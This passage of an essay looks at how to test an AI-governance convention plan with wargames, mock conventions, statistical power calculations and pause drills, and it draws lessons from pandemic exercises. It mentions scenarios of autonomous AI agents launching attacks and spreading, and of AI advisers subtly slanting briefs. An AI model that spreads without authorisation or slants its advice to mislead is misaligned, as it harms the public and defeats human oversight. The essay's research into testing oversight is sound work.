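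*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own launched the attack and are spreading around the world. Players' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but they wanted China's immediate help to stop a rogue AI from spreading.

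*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, just as an American company claims to have it already. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers Viral Uplift, in which a virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic. RAND also published a report in March 2026 on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method used with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks.

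| Scenario | Runs | Players | What players needed to know or have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per run | A credible way to check a company's claim to have built AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | Who launched the attack |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | Earlier warning of new diseases |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 per run | When a series of attacks becomes a national crisis |

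### Did anyone test a procedure?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues borrow a list of four kinds of policy game: those used to explore how a problem might develop, to compare play under different conditions, to invent new options, and to judge players against a standard. Testing a decision procedure requires a comparison. For example, some groups would face a crisis with one voting rule, and others would face the same crisis with a different rule.

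The published accounts of the three series contain no such comparison. In Intelligence Rising, players improvise their agreements. Since 2023 a newer version has included a set of policies for governing AI, which comes closer to a test, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those games out of their review. In RAND's games, every group follows the same procedure, the one American officials already use. These games therefore show how people behave under present arrangements or without any.

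They can still reveal what is missing. The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding to it, and they found international negotiations too slow to help. Both findings support MacAskill's basic idea of agreeing on a trigger and a meeting beforehand. But the officials had no agreed threshold, so it isn't surprising that they wanted one. A better test would give half the groups a threshold and see whether they decided sooner or spent just as long arguing about whether the attacks had crossed it.

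### How far to trust a game

Players are rarely the people who would make the real decisions. In Intelligence Rising, even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The mix of players also varied widely between RAND's runs of Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, compared with 1 of the 12 in the third. If those two groups had reached different decisions, nobody could have told whether experience or chance was the reason.

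Some exercises have participants who are closer to the real decision-makers. According to *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, members of two US House committees took part in an exercise on AI and cyber defence on 21 July 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, in which an enemy used AI to attack military networks faster than people could respond. Afterwards, the Army's principal cyber adviser asked whether people should be less involved in decisions about how to respond in wartime than in peacetime. Knowing how officials like him would answer is useful, but they face no consequences for the answers they give in a game.

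The designers' assumptions matter as much as the players' choices do. If a facilitator believes that alignment is very hard, a team that races ahead will lose control of its AI, and the game will seem to prove that racing is fatal. If the facilitator thinks alignment is easy, the same moves will seem to prove the opposite. Organisers could write down in advance how they will resolve the most important actions. They could also recruit facilitators who disagree about AI and have each of them run the game equally often under every voting rule, so that no rule benefits from one person's views.

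Girven describes the purpose of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness", which is the right claim for games of this kind. A single run can show that a plan fails to address an obvious question, but not how often the plan would work.

### How many games would it take?

Suppose organisers want to know whether one voting rule produces good outcomes more often than another. They should define a good outcome before they start, for instance that delegates adopt a text which outside judges think would stop the danger. Let p and q be the rates of good outcomes under the two rules, and let m be their average. With the usual standards, a 5% chance of seeing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, the number of games needed for each rule is

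n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

If the rates are 30% and 60%, the expression in the large brackets is about 1.94. Its square is 3.78, and dividing it by 0.09 gives 42 games for each rule, or 84 in all. At RAND's early pace of 52 games a year, 84 games would take about nineteen months.

A difference of 30 percentage points is very large. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of games needed, so organisers would need about 163 games for each rule to distinguish 30% from 45%.

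Existing series are far too small for such comparisons. Girven counted an average of six runs per scenario. With six games per rule, an experiment would detect a true difference between 30% and 60% only about 4% of the time, and the better rule would tie or do worse in about one experiment in five. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, but even that many, split between two rules, would be enough to detect the difference only about half the time.

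Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If organisers compare two equally good rules on five unrelated measures, using a 5% significance threshold, they have a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. They should therefore choose the main measure beforehand and treat results on the others as suggestions for later tests.

### War games as experiments

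Nuclear weapons researchers have already run war games as experiments. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players respond to a fictional crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither. Knowing that their own system was vulnerable did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. Confidence in their ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous, because it encouraged them to attack the enemy's forces.

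A test of voting rules needs roughly this design. The experiment also shows why a comparison is worthwhile, since many people would have expected fear to be the greater danger. If teams averaged about five players, each of the four versions had about 29 teams, so academic researchers could run an experiment of the necessary size.

AI players could make such experiments much cheaper, since a language model can play thousands of games. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models behave as people do by giving 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models differed from people on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.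 When the models simulated a team's discussion, the players agreed with each other to an absurd degree.

This is a serious defect for a mock convention, because voting rules exist to manage disagreement. Today's models are far better than those of 2024, so someone should repeat the comparison before drawing conclusions from AI players. In the meantime, AI players could help find mistakes in the rules. If AI delegates trying to exploit a draft treaty discover that one country can delay a vote forever, the drafters can fix the problem, whether or not real diplomats would have thought of the trick.

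### A programme of tests

The table lists a suggested test for each part of a convention. The exact standards are debatable, but organisers should publish them before the test. Otherwise, supporters could explain away any result.

| Part | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Apply the panel's rules to past data, then have a shadow panel make public forecasts | The rules would have declared an explosion when none was happening, or the forecasts are no better than extending current trends |
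| Voting rule | Hold mock conventions and assign their rules at random | Groups with a convention do no better than groups without one |
| One-month timetable | Give experienced negotiators five days and a prepared draft on one subject | They cannot agree on a text |
| AI advisers | Put deliberate flaws in some of their briefs | Delegates miss most of the flaws, or object to sound briefs about as often |
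| Pause | Stop a real training run for a day | Inspectors need more than a week to confirm that work has stopped |

#### The trigger

Organisers could begin by applying the panel's rules to the data available at the end of each quarter since, say, 2020. The arrival of reasoning models would be a good test, because progress sped up without an intelligence explosion. Panel members already know what happened, so people who have not followed the field should apply the rules, or the organisers should disguise the dates and names.

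Since no intelligence explosion has happened, past data can show whether the rules raise false alarms but not whether they would miss a real one. Even the evidence on false alarms is limited. If the rules raised none in 24 quarters of data, the true rate could still be as high as 12% a quarter (at 95% confidence), which would mean a 39% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Ruling out a rate above 2% a quarter would take 149 quarters without a false alarm, or about 37 years of data.

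To test for misses, organisers would have to invent data in which an explosion begins. They could mix these data with invented histories of steady progress and see whether the panel picked out the explosions. If the panel caught all 42 of 42 invented explosions, organisers could conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 93% of explosions like those. This result may not apply to a real explosion, which may look unlike anything the organisers imagined.

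A shadow panel with no power could then work in real time. Every month it would publish its estimate of the probability that an intelligence explosion had begun, along with forecasts of events that will soon be settled, such as whether Claude will lead half of Anthropic's AI research by June. Organisers could score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not occur and 0.64 if it does, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

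With ten questions a month, the panel would have 120 scores after a year. There would be little reason to let its judgement override the statistics if its forecasts were no better than a simple extension of current trends. Better forecasts would be encouraging, though forecasting next month's figures is easier than recognising an intelligence explosion.

Organisers should also check what the trigger would miss if progress were slow. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios, each with two endings, for testing policies in this way. In one ending, AI development mostly levels off, but in December 2027 a group removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. Hackers use the uncensored copies widely, and governments hurriedly ban the publication of large models. No intelligence explosion happens, so MacAskill's panel would have no reason to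 call a convention. The plan would need a separate way to deal with such a crisis.

#### The convention

Mock conventions should first test whether having a convention helps at all. Organizers would randomly assign groups to face the crisis with no agreed procedure, with MacAskill's arrangement, or with approval voting. At 42 games per version, this would take 126 games, or about 171 under the stricter statistical standard that suits three comparisons.

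Judges should score the results without knowing which rule produced them. The organisers could also ask outvoted delegations whether they would comply. A president who decides alone will usually finish faster, and the answers would give some idea of how much compliance is lost by deciding that way. The organisers should give some groups a mistaken majority, as Córdova and colleagues did in effect when they split the facts about job candidates between players. For example, one small country's delegate might hold the only report showing that a safeguard had failed. The organisers could then count how often that report changed the decision under each rule.

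Two-hour games cannot test whether delegates could draft treaties in a month. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that full-scale war games can last more than a week and take months or even more than a year to plan, so nobody will run 84 of them, but a few would still be useful. A game could give experienced treaty lawyers a good draft on one subject and five days to finish it, more than twice the time MacAskill's month allows per subject, with no real government to satisfy. If they failed, that would be strong evidence that a month is too short. We would learn much less if they succeeded, because real delegates also have to consult their governments.

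#### The advisers

Organisers could test whether delegates catch bad advice by giving some groups a sound AI brief and others a brief with deliberate flaws. Some flaws should be factual, such as a wrong estimate of how many chips a hidden site could hold. Others should be in emphasis, such as omitting an option or describing a long pause as eccentric. Google DeepMind's experiment with charities suggests that the second kind would be much harder for people to notice.

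The sound briefs are necessary because delegates who expect a trick may see flaws in every brief. A group that objects to 70% of flawed briefs and 60% of sound ones can barely tell them apart.

Organisers can also use planted errors to estimate how many genuine ones remain. Suppose they plant 20 errors in a long brief, and delegates find 12 of them along with 9 genuine errors. If genuine errors are about as easy to find as planted ones, delegates have caught about 60% of both. The brief therefore had about 15 genuine errors, of which about 6 remain. If planted errors are easier to find, more than 6 remain.

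Organisers must tell the players about the flaws afterwards and keep the briefs out of real policy work. They would also have to repeat the test with each generation of AI, since delegates who catch today's flaws may miss flaws presented by a more persuasive system.

#### The pause

A drill should time the whole process of stopping a training run, because switching off the machines would be the quick part, as it was in the pauses of 2026. The drill would begin with a mock finding from the panel, at a time nobody in the companies knew in advance. It would end when inspectors had confirmed that the training run had stopped and that nobody had moved the work to another site.

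A one-day stop would lengthen a three-month training run by about 1%, and the company could resume from its latest saved copy of the model. That short delay would be worth it to learn who has to approve the order and whether inspectors can get into the building. Later drills could include research by AI agents, which is harder to check. A drill at both American and Chinese sites would be the most valuable, but the two governments would first have to let inspectors in.

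### Faults that nobody repairs

A rehearsal can reveal problems that then go unfixed. In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient to cope with such a pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need for more capacity in social care. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had completed work on only eight of them, partly because it had moved officials to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

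The United States rehearsed a flu pandemic between January and August 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, a virus from China spread to a dozen American states and beyond, infecting 110 million Americans and killing 586,000. During the exercise, federal agencies were confused about who was in charge, and states could not get enough protective equipment. Officials described these problems in a draft report that October, and much the same ones appeared the following spring in the Covid-19 pandemic.

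The American government had some excuse because it had only a few months to act, but the British government had more than three years. Exercise Cygnus also shows how a designer's assumptions can mislead. Its scenario began several weeks into a flu outbreak, so participants rehearsed coping with very large numbers of sick and dying people. They got little practice in stopping a different virus from spreading, which Britain needed to do in early 2020.

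Anyone who rehearses a convention should therefore decide beforehand what happens to the findings. Each fault should be assigned to a named official with a deadline, and the organisers should run that part of the exercise again afterwards. They should also publish the results promptly. The British government did not publish its report on Cygnus until October 2020, too late for outsiders to press for repairs in time. If a fault cannot be fixed, governments should change the plan to allow for it. For instance, if a drill shows that stopping all large training runs takes three weeks, the panel needs to raise the alarm at least three weeks before the runs have to be stopped.

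### What no rehearsal can settle

It is hardest to test whether a leader with a great deal to gain would keep a promise to stop. A player who gives up an imaginary superintelligence loses nothing and may enjoy being generous. The frequent deception in Intelligence Rising doesn't show that a real leader would break the promise, because cheating in a game has no real consequences either. Organisers could pay players according to how well their country does, but no prize would be comparable to permanent control over the most powerful technology in history.

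Games also cannot show how rivals would respond to a broken promise, because players can threaten to attack a data centre without ever having to do it. A few hundred players cannot show whether billions of people would accept a convention's decision, although surveys in countries without a vote would give some warning.

A real drill requires a sacrifice from leaders, so their response gives some evidence, though limited, about whether they would keep a promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 40% chance of keeping its promise to pause. A government that would keep it has a 95% chance of agreeing to a one-day drill, and a government that would break it has an 80% chance, since one day is a small sacrifice and refusing looks bad. If the government agrees, the probability that it would keep its promise rises only from 40% to 44%. If it refuses, the probability falls to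 14%.

A successful drill should therefore do little to reassure other countries about the leader's intentions, even if it teaches them a lot about switches and inspectors. A refusal would be a strong warning, and those countries would want to receive it while they could still withhold chips or equipment.
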